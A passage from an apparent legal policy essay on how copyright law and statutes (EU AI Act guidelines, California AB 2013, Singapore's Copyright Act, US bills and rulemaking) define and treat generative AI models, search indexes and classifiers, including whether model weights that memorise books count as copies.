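The claim about patterns correctly describes what training does to most works, such as *Sandman Slim*. It is hard to reconcile with the *Harry Potter* experiment if it is meant to cover every work, because a pattern that determines the next 300 pages of a book is equivalent to the text of those pages. Guadamuz's analogy with a reader has the same difficulty. Developers post weights on websites for others to download, which a person who has memorized a poem cannot do with the memory.

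### The index holds more than the weights

A positional index meets every definition of a copy better than a language model does. A program can restore every work from it without guessing or knowing the book beforehand. It is plainly a reproduction under the Munich court's test, and it also meets Lemley and Cooper's. American judges never doubted that HathiTrust's stored texts were copies, but they excused the copying because of how the libraries used the texts.

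The fact that a system stores a work cannot by itself explain why the law should tolerate search and prohibit generation. A rule against storing works would apply much more clearly to a search index than to Llama, which holds some books and not others.

A more promising difference is who controls the stored text. Google kept its index private and limited the snippets that users could see. Anyone who obtained the index could have ignored those limits and printed the books. A chatbot company that keeps its weights private and filters out long quotations is in much the same position as Google, if the filter works. A developer who publishes weights gives up that control, because whoever downloads them chooses the prompt and the decoding rule. For a memorised book, publishing the weights resembles publishing the index. This isn't true of most other works, because they could be recovered in full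 from the index but not from the weights.

The libraries could show that searching the full text of a book requires storing it, but a language model has no obvious need to reproduce *Harry Potter*. Theoretical work that Haviv and colleagues cite suggests that some learning tasks require retaining information about individual examples. But those results do not establish whether that information is an author's expression or something copyright does not protect, so a developer cannot yet use them to justify keeping any particular book.

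### Whether a classifier could be a copy

Most classifiers would not count as copies under any of these tests. A spam filter, for example, might give each of 50,000 words a number for how strongly it suggests spam. The filter is the same size whether it is trained on a thousand emails or a million, and it does not record word order. Nobody could recover an email from it, except perhaps a very unusual one.

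Other classifiers contain complete copies of their training documents. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new document by finding the most similar documents in its training set and giving it the label that most of them have. It does no training in the usual sense and just stores the full text of every example. Its users see only a label such as "spam", but anyone with the file can read every document. The model would be a copy under the London judge's reasoning, because it stores the works, and also under the Munich court's.

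Ranking models built from language models fall in between. A company may take a model that has memorised a novel and use only its probabilities for "yes" and "no" to score search results. Users of the search engine could not extract the novel, but restricting the output does not remove anything from the weights. Further training might restore the model's ability to write, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments, unless the training for ranking had already overwritten the memorised text. Only testing the model would show whether the text had been overwritten.

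| System | What a user receives | What someone with the file can recover | A copy, if recovery is the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional index | Links and snippets | The full text, apart from details such as punctuation | Yes |
| Spam filter with one number per word | A label | Almost nothing | No |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | A label | Every stored document | Yes |
| Ranking model made from a language model | An order of results | Possibly text that the language model had memorised | Depends on the model and the work |
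| Llama 3.1 70B, for *Harry Potter* | New text, or the book | Nearly the whole book | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B, for *Sandman Slim* | New text | Nothing substantial so far | No, on present evidence |

The same legal classification would have different consequences depending on whether the owner publishes the model. The owner of a nearest-neighbour classifier who keeps it on a private server could rely on the cases about search and plagiarism detection, since no reader receives the documents. If the owner published the file, calling it a classifier would not help, because the file would be a collection of other people's documents that anyone could open.

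## Defining a generative model in statute

Calling a model a classifier does not change what its file contains. But a legislature that wants a special rule for generative models has to define them, and its wording determines who needs permission. American judges can mostly avoid this problem because fair use lets them consider one system at a time.

That freedom makes it harder for developers to know the rules before they act. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) coded 40 laws, rulings and policy documents issued since 2019, mainly from the EU and the United States. It found that EU rules apply to every developer in advance, while American rules are precise but fragmentary and come only after litigation. Anyone who wants to know the rule before copying a library needs a statutory definition.

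### Technique, capability and purpose

Lawmakers can define a class of models by how the models work, by what they can do, or by what people use them for.

A statutory definition based on technique is precise but soon becomes outdated. Defining a generative model as one trained to predict the next word, for example, would exclude the many image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures, as well as BERT, which learns by filling in missing words but can still be made to generate text. It would also include the simple word-count models that old phone keyboards used to suggest the next word.

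California legislators changed their definition of generative AI in 2024 while drafting SB 942, a bill on AI-made content. LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation, shows both versions. An earlier draft referred to "deep learning models that can generate text, images, and other content". The replacement doesn't mention deep learning and covers any AI that can generate synthetic content resembling its training data. The bill also applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, which excludes small statistical programs even if they meet the definition.

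Defining a generative model by its capability also causes problems. A program using the table that counted which word follows which in two sentences about a cat and a dog can write "the dog sat on the mat", which appears in neither sentence but has the same structure as both. Read literally, California's replacement wording classifies this seven-row table as generative AI. Nobody would sue over the table, but the same reading covers much of ordinary statistics.

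The word "can" matters more in practice. If a company uses a language model only to sort support tickets, a capability test still covers the model because it can write song lyrics, even if no customer ever sees text from it. Drafters can raise the threshold with words such as "competently", as the EU did for general-purpose models. That excludes the cat and dog table, but somebody then has to judge competence.

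A definition by purpose would treat the ticket sorter sensibly, but the developer usually states the purpose. The EU's AI Act, which is mainly a product safety law, defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its own instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a copyright exemption relied on that definition, a developer could largely choose how its model was classified.

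Courts can limit relabelling by judging purpose from what a developer did, not from the label it chose. A statute can also require a new classification when the product changes. California's training-data law, for example, applies again whenever a developer retrains or fine-tunes a generative system in a way that materially changes it. A similar clause could reclassify the ticket sorter once its owner lets customers write lyrics with it. But the owner would already have copied the works, so the clause could only require disclosure or payment from then on, or forbid the new use.

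### The wording in force in Europe

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines an activity, text and data mining (TDM), but not a generative model. The definition, reproduced in *General Provisions*, covers automated techniques "aimed at analysing text and data" to generate information. Most of the debate has concerned the word "information", but the words "aimed at analysing" deserve as much attention because they tie the definition to the purpose of the copying. Counting words in an article is plainly aimed at analysis. Fetching the same article so that a chatbot can retell it to a reader fits the definition much less well, even though both are automated.

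The verb "generate" is also misleading, because EU law uses it broadly. The directive describes mining as generating information. Under the AI Act, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the Act's definitions, reproduced online in the European Commission's *Article 3*, list predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. A spam filter generates predictions, so it is an AI system just as a chatbot is. A copyright rule for "AI systems" would therefore cover nearly every model that learns from data.

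Lists of examples do not solve the problem. CMS's *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, discusses a 2018 definition that listed search engines, voice assistants and speech recognition as examples of AI software but did not mention programs that write text. Legislators left the definition out of the final Act, and its examples mainly reflect what people associated with AI in 2018.

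The AI Act's copyright duties, which include a policy for respecting opt-outs, apply to a narrower class, the "general-purpose AI model". Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, the definition should be based on a model's key functional characteristics. The definition uses the word "including" to introduce training on a large amount of data with self-supervision, where the model learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it, so this technique is an example and not a requirement. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, even if it is sold only inside another product.

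The word "generative" does not appear in the definition, which has an odd result for copyright. A program that writes only advertising jingles might fall outside it because it does one thing, even though it competes directly with the composers whose jingles it learned from. A model that does a hundred tasks with little connection to anyone's livelihood would still have to respect opt-outs. The definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Developers copy works during that period, so nobody can be sure at the time of copying whether the finished model will qualify.

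### California's disclosure law

California has the clearest statutory definition of generative AI that deals with training data. Assembly Bill 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), defines generative AI as AI that can produce "derived synthetic content" which "emulates the structure and characteristics" of the data it learned from. The content may be text, pictures, video or sound.

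Most of this wording came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The wording describes a capability, but "emulates" adds a comparison between output and training data. This comparison is close to the limit Stober and Dornis put on their own argument.

The law requires only that developers publish a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether any of the data is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Developers do not have to ask permission or name individual works. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022 that the public in California can use.

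Drafters can control the reach of a broad definition through exemptions and the meaning of "training". The law exempts a system only if its "sole purpose" is security or flying aircraft, or if a developer built it for national security and offers it only to a federal body. The word "sole" makes it harder to avoid the law by relabelling a product, since a chatbot with a security feature does not qualify. "Training" includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, but the law does not mention documents that a system retrieves when a user asks a question. A company that runs retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) on news articles must disclose what its model was trained on, but apparently not which newspapers its answers draw on.

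The definition covers some products that people would call search. The law firm Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* suggests that it could include conversational product searches, shopping assistants and virtual try-on features. This does little harm in a disclosure law, because a shop that wrongly thinks it is covered just publishes an unnecessary web page.

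### Proposals that did not become law

In April 2024 Adam Schiff, then a member of the US House of Representatives, introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act. The bill would have required developers to notify the Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a model. The requirement would also have applied to existing models, with penalties starting at $5,000 and no upper limit. The bill covered models designed to generate expressive material and built into consumer products. A ranking model would fall outside this definition even if its owner could make it generate text, because it was not designed to do so.

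The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senator Peter Welch reintroduced a later proposal, the TRAIN Act, in July 2025. It would instead let a copyright owner who believes that a developer trained a generative model on their work obtain a subpoena for the training records. The definition would then matter at an earlier stage, since a developer could resist the subpoena by arguing that its model is not generative. This bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

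The British House of Lords tried to avoid defining generative AI. In January 2025 it added clauses to the Data (Use and Access) Bill aimed at operators of web crawlers and general-purpose AI models with links to the United Kingdom. The clauses would have required ministers to make these operators comply with British copyright law wherever the copying took place. Crawlers are easier to identify than generative models, but search engines also use crawlers, so the clauses would have treated Google's ordinary indexing like the collection of data for Gemini.

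The House of Commons removed the clauses. Peers then proposed several versions that focused on disclosure, but conceded in June. The resulting Act instead required the UK government to publish a report on copyright and AI, which it did in March 2026.

A Lords committee had published its own report on the question earlier that month. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the committee wants a "licensing-first" approach to generative AI and rejects any broad new commercial exception for data mining. Such an exception would also protect the makers of spam filters and tools that read medical scans. Without a definition that separates these tools from generative models, a refusal aimed at chatbots would also apply to them.

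### Singapore's two-part definition

Singapore defines an activity, as the EU does, but adds a second part written with machine learning in mind. Section 243 of its Copyright Act 2021 provides that "computational data analysis" includes

- using a computer program to identify, extract and analyse information from a work, and
- using a work "as an example of a type of information or data" to improve how a program functions in relation to that type.

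Using a program to count the words in a novel fits the first part. Training an image recogniser on photographs fits the second part, and is the example the Act gives. Unlike the EU's wording, the second part does not require the program to produce any information.

*Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception*, by the Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a professional body for lawyers, examines the definition after a roundtable with rightholders and developers. The central difficulty was a minister's assurance to Parliament in 2021 that the analysis "does not make use of the expressive nature of the works", so it would not harm their owners. That is Sag's idea of non-expressive use, and many who had asked for the exception gave the same reason. According to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to revise copyright law in data analytics boost*, respondents to an official consultation said that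 data mining does not compete with the expressive value of the works. If the minister's statement limited the exception, developers could not rely on it to train models on the way authors write.

The Academy concluded that nothing in the section restricts analysis to a work's unprotected elements. A program may need an image's expressive features to recognise images of that type. A program that records word order and word choice is recording how an author expresses ideas, so a developer could hardly analyse a book without analysing its expression. Singapore's courts can use a minister's speech to confirm what a statute means or to resolve an ambiguity, but not to override clear text. The Academy also pointed to the equivalent British exception for non-commercial research, which permits analysis of "anything recorded in the work".

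On this reading the definition includes training a language model, because each passage is an example of text and adjusting the weights improves a program in relation to text. The Academy noted the argument that training goes beyond traditional data mining, but thought it affected only the first part of the definition. The reading is persuasive as a matter of language, but it leaves a gap in the justification. Parliament heard that owners would lose nothing because the analysis does not use their expression, and that reason is weakest when the program generates text.

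The Academy did not try to close the gap. It chose not to reopen the policy choice and proposed no change to the definition. Its two recommendations concern the conditions attached to the exception, which do most of the limiting:

- the developer must make the copy for the analysis, or to prepare the work for it, and use it for nothing else;
- the developer may give copies to others only to verify the results or for collaborative research or study;
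- the developer must have lawful access to the work, so getting round a paywall is not allowed;
- the source must not itself be an infringing copy, with an allowance for people who did not know.

The report proposes letting a company send works to a specialist who analyses them on its behalf, which the current text does not clearly permit. It also proposes stating explicitly that access in breach of a contract is not lawful access. This second change would be in tension with the rule that contracts cannot override the exception. Under that rule, a publisher cannot, for example, limit subscribers to non-commercial analysis. But it can control who has access, and the Academy concedes that limits on access may often restrict copying indirectly.

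In Singapore, ROSS's training of a ranking model to match questions with passages would fit the second part of the definition, since each memo was an example that improved the program. The conditions would be harder to meet. LegalEase's writers borrowed from Westlaw's headnotes and passed the results to ROSS. Supplying copies to another company for training is not verification, so ROSS would probably have to call the arrangement collaborative research. That argument has some support, because the Academy thinks collaboration may include joint work between data specialists and developers in different organisations. The Academy's proposal on outsourcing would not help, because ROSS bought the data but did the analysis itself.

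The exception also covers only copying done in Singapore. If a rightholder sues in another country, the Academy thinks the court there would be unlikely to accept Singapore's exception as a defence.

### Eight systems and four definitions

The table applies four of these definitions to eight systems. The text and data mining column concerns the copying needed to build or run each system, while the other columns concern the system or the model inside it. Almost no court has applied any of the definitions to systems like these. The entry for chatbot training under the mining definition follows Szpunar's non-binding advice to the Court of Justice. The other entries are inferences from the definitions' wording, which a court might read differently.

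| System | Text and data mining (EU) | AI system (EU) | General-purpose AI model (EU) | Generative AI (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression spam filter | Yes | Yes, on the wording | No | No |
| Keyword index | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Language-model ranker | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model | Arguable |
| Embedding search | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
| Legal search tool like ROSS's | Yes | Yes | No | No |
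| Machine translation | Yes | Yes | Not if it only translates | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes for training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot with RAG | Yes for training, doubtful for retrieval | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A regression spam filter scores an email by adding up a learned number for each word. It infers a prediction from an input, so it is an AI system on the wording of the EU AI Act, though the Commission's guidelines on the definition may narrow this. A keyword index follows rules that a programmer wrote and learns nothing, so calling a lookup an inference would stretch the word. The search engine around the index is more likely to qualify, because it almost certainly uses a trained ranking model. Building the index still counts as text and data mining, since a program analyses text to produce information about where words occur.

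Whether a language-model ranker counts as generative under California's definition depends on whether the system is taken to be the product or the underlying model. The ranker that Alibaba's researchers built scores each document from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the product generates no synthetic content. But the model may still be able to write, and the definition includes AI that "can" generate such content. A developer would argue that the definition applies to the product, and a rightholder that it applies to the weights. Under the AI Act, the question is whether the model still performs many tasks competently after its training as a ranker. A ranker based on BERT would probably fail that test, while one made by lightly adapting a large language model might pass.

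**Embedding search.** An embedding model does not itself generate text in any ordinary sense. Researchers have recovered short texts from embeddings, but they needed a second model to write the text out. It is less clear whether an embedding model is general-purpose. People use the same embeddings to search, sort and group documents, which looks like a range of tasks. The model's maker could reply that it performs only one task, producing embeddings, and that other programs do the rest.

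**Legal search.** This is the only system in the table that resembles one an American appeals court has held unlawful for copying protected material in training. It is also one of the three clearly outside both narrower definitions, because it showed users public judicial opinions and generated no text. If a statute had put special duties only on generative AI, Thomson Reuters would have had to rely on the general law.

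A machine translation program easily meets California's definition of generative AI, because it produces new text and learned to do so by imitating the texts it was trained on. This classification is less strange than it may seem to the many people who don't think of such a program as a rival to authors. Many of the training texts are translations that people wrote and own, and the program can replace translations they would otherwise have sold. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes a model that only translates, however many languages it covers, if translation counts as one task. A chatbot that produces the same translation would be using a general-purpose model.

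For a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), California's definition covers the whole product, but the disclosure duty applies only to the training data. As for text and data mining, the system fetches an article for each answer and puts it into a prompt. It analyses the article, but the purpose is to write a reply, which may contain the article's expression. Szpunar thought that whether the technical copies made in the process need permission depends on the circumstances.

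Only a chatbot's model clearly meets all four definitions. The definition of mining covers the building of all eight systems, so it cannot separate generation from search, and it was never meant to. Singapore's definition would give much the same results for training. The two narrower definitions both cover chatbots but differ on translators, and it is unclear whether either covers rankers, where search and generation overlap.

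### Three drafting strategies

A legislature that accepts an imperfect definition must still decide where in the statute to use it. It could require permission for copying in general and exempt search, or it could leave analysis unrestricted and make a special rule for generative systems. It could also permit all analysis and attach conditions to what the system shows people.

Suppose a company copies 100,000 news articles in January and builds a search engine from them. In June it adds written answers that draw on the same copies. In December it trains a writing assistant on the articles and sells it.

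| Step | Exemption for search | Rule for generative systems | Neutral rule with conditions on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: links and short extracts | Exempt | Outside the rule | Allowed |
| June: written answers | Needs permission, if search means links and extracts | Covered only if the rule extends to retrieval | Allowed unless answers follow the articles recognisably |
| December: writing assistant | Needs permission | Covered | Allowed unless its output reproduces the articles |

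#### An exemption for search

Listing exempt uses makes sense only where other copying needs permission. Britain comes close to this, because its one mining exception covers only non-commercial research. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its (previously) preferred proposal on copyright* describes the exception that ministers dropped as broad. That exception would have covered much more than chatbots, and an exemption for search alone would restore very little of the rest. Developers of translation software, spam filters and medical tools would all need licences until the list included those uses.

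Search is also hard to define. A shared vocabulary for crawlers, drafted by internet engineers, defines it by whether a use directs people to the content's source. This deliberately excludes written summaries. It would also exclude ROSS, whose tool never sent anyone to a headnote, and that seems right if the exemption exists because search brings readers to the works it copies. But a search company trains its ranking model on some pages to rank others, and a strict reading would exempt the index but not the model that makes it useful. A drafter could extend the exemption to models used only for ranking, but would then have to decide how to treat ranking models that can also generate text.

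#### A rule limited to generative systems

The more a law requires, the more the wording of its definition matters. If a disclosure law applied by mistake to a small company that trains a translation program on ten million web pages, someone would spend a few days writing a summary of the data. If a licensing law applied by mistake, and a licence cost one cent a page, the company would owe $100,000 before it had a customer. California could use a loose definition because its law requires little. Kochetkov found similarly light requirements more widely, since none of his 40 documents gives developers a general duty to credit authors for training on their work.

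A drafter who wants a heavier duty could attach it to the sale of the generative service instead of the copying. The definition would then apply to an existing product, so nobody would have to predict at the time of copying what the company will build. The ticket sorter would fall outside it until its owner offered customers a writing tool. The drawback for authors is that a duty that begins at the sale is easier to write as a payment than as a right to refuse. This approach would therefore suit India's proposed royalty on revenue better than the consent that most British respondents asked for.

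The rule would also have to explicitly cover retrieval. Otherwise the company in the example could run its June service without training any model on the articles, and the rule would not protect newspapers from the use that worries many of them most.

#### A neutral rule with conditions on output

This strategy needs no definition of a generative model, a considerable advantage given the table of eight systems. Szpunar's proposals in the *Like Company* case come close to it, because he accepted mining in general and placed the limits on answers. According to the CJEU, he thought a chatbot generally infringes a publisher's right to make its articles available online when the articles' form of expression is systematically recognisable in the chatbot's answers. A single close paraphrase might therefore breach only the reproduction right. A legislature could adopt similar wording for books, music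 and pictures.

The statute would then have to define "output" instead. Text shown to a user is an obvious case. A developer who publishes weights shows no text to anyone, but if others can readily recover a novel from the file, the developer has in effect given them a copy. A sensible clause would treat both cases alike. It would also have to set how difficult recovery must be before the rule stops applying, even though researchers keep finding easier methods.

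A statute that set conditions only on output would have let ROSS win, since nothing from Westlaw reached its users. A legislature that agrees with the Third Circuit would have to add a condition about markets, like Japan's exclusion of uses that unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the statute protected them, though still easier than under fair use if the statute gave examples.

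Conditions on copied output do not help a novelist who loses sales to machine-written books that copy nobody. Legislators who want to compensate such losses could put a levy on generated books, music and pictures, as Lucchi suggested for AI output in general. They would still need to define generated content, but the definition would apply to goods on sale, whose makers know how they were produced, so officials would not have to classify a model before anyone had decided what to use it for.

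## Who should write and update the definition

Any definition of a generative model will need revising, because engineers keep building systems that its drafters did not foresee. Within a few years of ChatGPT's release, they were making ranking models from the same kind of model that writes its answers. A legislature can revise the wording itself, give a regulator the power to define or update the term, leave the term to judges, or refer to standards that engineers write. The EU has tried more than one of these approaches since it proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the United States already has a regulator that writes detailed rules on data mining and copyright.

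### For and against delegation

If a statute covers models that can competently write text, and a company adapts a language model to rank search results, someone has to test whether the adapted model can still write competently. A regulator can hire engineers to do this, publish their method and replace it when a better one appears, whereas a legislature would have to amend the statute to change the method.

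This argument assumes that the regulator has the engineers it needs. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models.

Mistakes in statutes also last a long time. The EU's definition of TDM dates from 2019, and lawyers still disagree about whether it covers generative training. A regulator with power over the definition could have settled the question within months. But the answer determines whether developers need authors' permission, and unelected officials would have made that choice while presenting it as a technical update.

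Companies lobby legislatures as well as regulators, but regulators consult on technical documents that large developers can pay people to read and illustrators probably never hear about.

Delegation can also leave companies waiting for the rules. In 2022, EU governments wanted to leave part of the AI Act's high-risk category to a later act of the Commission. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, objected that investors would have no certainty until that act appeared. In copyright, the uncertainty would continue after the first definition, since a developer cannot undo copying that was lawful when it took place. Any change to the definition would need a date from which it applied to new copies.

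### The annex that the Commission could have amended

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) relied on delegation to define "artificial intelligence system". The definition covered software built with at least one technique from an annex that could generate outputs such as content, predictions or recommendations. Member states commented on the definition in *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a Council working paper.

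The annex had three entries. The first was machine learning and the second was approaches that use logic or encoded knowledge. The third, as quoted in Minimize Regret's *AI Regulation* (2021), was "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". The blog post's heading was "Everything is an AI Technique", which is only a slight exaggeration. The word-count table for the sentences about the cat and the dog would have been an AI system. ("Search" here meant trying out possible solutions to a problem, as a chess program does, but a publisher's lawyer could have tried to apply it to Google.)

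According to a recital in *European Union Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission was to keep this list up to date through delegated acts, which are binding laws it adopts under a power in a statute. The EU treaties allow such acts to change only a statute's non-essential elements, and the European Parliament or the Council of member states' governments can block them. It is debatable whether the list was non-essential, because software that used no listed technique fell outside the whole Act. The Commission could therefore have extended the Act to a new industry by adding one entry.

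In December 2022 the Council narrowed the definition of AI to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to separate AI from simpler software, according to Futurium's *Council of EU*. A summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), called the change slight, but the change removed the entry on statistics.

The final Act, published in July 2024, dropped the list. The deciding test in its definition is whether a system infers how to generate outputs. The Act names techniques only in a recital, which the Commission has no power to amend.

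### Guidelines on simple statistics

Dropping the list left open how simple a program can be before it stops counting as AI. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines on this. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the final version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in July.

The guidelines exclude several kinds of program:

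- databases that sort or filter records by fixed criteria;
- software that only describes data, such as a chart of average sales;
- chess programs that follow rules their programmers wrote;
- predictors that apply a basic statistical rule, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

The word-count table probably falls into the last group, so it would have been AI under the 2021 proposal and is probably not AI now. A keyword index resembles the database, but its classification is less clear because the guidelines list searching and matching among the operations that knowledge-based AI systems use.

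Regression is harder to classify. The guidelines give a spam filter that learns from labelled emails as an example of an AI system. But they exclude systems that accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods", because these do not go beyond basic data processing. Many spam filters use logistic regression, and it is unclear whether the exclusion covers regression itself or only tools that speed up or approximate it. The guidelines could therefore support classifying such a filter either way.

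Under one test in the guidelines, long use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. If copyright law borrowed this test, a statistical method could fall outside the definition once it had been in use long enough, even if developers still trained it on other people's works.

### A threshold of 10²³ operations

The Commission chose a numerical threshold to define general-purpose AI models. This threshold matters for copyright because the AI Act's copyright duties apply only to developers of these models.

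Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model presumptively qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission thought it impossible to list every task that would make a model general. The amount of computation combines the model's size with the amount of training, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. For many language models, the guidelines approximate it as

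operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" here means the model's weights. The 6 comes from the roughly two operations per weight needed to process one token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²² operations, just under the threshold. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³, well over it. These are roughly the figures for the smallest models in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Both models generate text, and the training datasets for both would contain vast numbers of protected works.

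| Training run | Parameters | Tokens processed | Operations | Over 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens, once | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | No |
| 15 trillion tokens, once | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| The same 2 trillion tokens, twice | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| 10,000 novels, a hundred times | 7 billion | 130 billion | 5.5 × 10²¹ | No |

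In the third row, the developer crosses the mark without copying any more works. In the last row, the developer trains only on novels, which I assume are about 130,000 tokens each, and repeats them often enough that the model would probably memorise many of them. That model is still below the mark by a factor of about 18.

The Commission's examples show the same effect. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters takes 7.5 × 10²² operations to train, which is below the threshold, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it because its developer used about eleven times as many tokens. Developers may also be off by 30% in their estimates, so the 7-billion-parameter model above could be on either side of the threshold.

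The guidelines call training compute "an imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is. It is a worse proxy for the use of works, which it was never meant to measure. Larger models tend to train on more text, but near the threshold, the compute figure is of little use for determining whose books a developer copied.

The Commission allows exceptions to its training-compute threshold in both directions. For example, a music generator that can sing lyrics is not a general-purpose model if it does nothing else competently, even though it was trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. The Commission would therefore probably also exempt a program that writes only advertising jingles.

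The threshold also changed quickly. In April 2025, the working paper for the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed 10²², as the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The July guidelines raised it tenfold. The Commission explained in a footnote that some of its original reference models came from universities and non-profit groups, which it thought unrepresentative. Supporters of delegation can cite this as an error that officials corrected in three months. Opponents can point out that the 7-billion-parameter model would have been subject to copyright duties under the first threshold but is exempt under the second, and that nobody voted on the change.

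Even the higher threshold leaves many models to supervise. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computation and another 126 that might qualify, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### Which of the European texts bind

| Text | Does it bind developers and courts? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|
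| AI Act's definitions | Yes | Parliament and Council, by a new law |
| AI Act's mark of 10²⁵ operations for models presumed to pose systemic risks | Yes, though a developer can contest the classification | The Commission, by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Guidelines on AI systems | No | The Commission alone |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models, including the 10²³ mark | No | The Commission alone |

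Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it could reject either set of guidelines. The guidelines on general-purpose models apply only to the Act, so they do not affect the meaning of "text and data mining" in the copyright directive.

They still matter because the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A developer who disagrees with the 10²³ threshold can go to court, but few will want to bring the first case.

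Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone deadlines. Mayer Brown's law-firm summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the definition of an AI system and gives 10²³ as the current threshold. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, still links to its guidelines on AI systems. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also answered common questions about general-purpose models, but those answers clarify the rules without revising them.

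### Delegation after Loper Bright

American regulators have less freedom to interpret ambiguous statutes than they used to. From 1984, under Chevron deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judges would have read it differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The fisheries statute did not clearly specify who should pay. The Supreme Court overruled Chevron and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may give weight to an agency's view if its reasoning persuades them.

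The Court still allows Congress to expressly authorize an agency to define a statutory term by regulation, and Chief Justice Roberts cited statutes that do so. In those cases, a court checks that the delegation is constitutional, that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and that it gave sound reasons.

How much weight a court gives the Copyright Office's definition depends on how the statute is drafted, as two imaginary statutes show. Each requires developers to pay for training a "generative AI model". The first leaves the phrase undefined, and the Office issues a rule that includes language models adapted for ranking. If a search company sues, the judge decides what Congress meant and treats the Office's rule as one argument among others. The second statute gives the phrase "the meaning that the Register of Copyrights prescribes by regulation", and tells the Register, who heads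 the Office, to include models that can readily be made to write. To overturn the same rule, the search company would have to show that it exceeds this power or lacks good reasons, which is much harder.

Express delegation has limits too. Congress must give the agency a guiding principle, although the Supreme Court accepted a fairly loose one in 2025 when it upheld the fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Judges also look for clear authorisation when an agency claims power over a question of great economic importance, and payment for AI training would probably count as one. A 2024 ruling, *Corner Post*, lets a company challenge a federal regulation within six years of first being harmed by it, so a start-up founded in 2035 could challenge a definition from 2028.

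### The section 1201 rulemaking

American copyright law already leaves some details about data mining to the Librarian of Congress. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on an e-book. Someone who breaks the lock can be liable even if the copying that follows is fair use. Congress therefore told the Librarian to grant exemptions every three years, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, for classes of works where the prohibition would prevent lawful uses.

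Authors Alliance and two other organisations asked for an exemption for text and data mining research, and the Librarian of Congress granted one in October 2021. It lets researchers at non-profit universities break the digital locks on e-books and films to mine them for scholarly research and teaching. The university must own the copies or hold a licence without a time limit. Researchers may look at the works only to verify their findings.

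The university must also use "effective security measures". The rule defines these as measures that copyright owners and universities have agreed on or, if there are none, the measures the university uses for its own highly confidential information. Few legislators would have thought of this fallback, and it saves the Office from updating a list of encryption standards.

The Librarian renewed the exemption in October 2024 after hearing how it had worked, and widened it so that researchers at other universities could use an existing collection for their own projects. It expires in 2027 unless the Librarian renews it again, so rightholders get a chance to object every three years.

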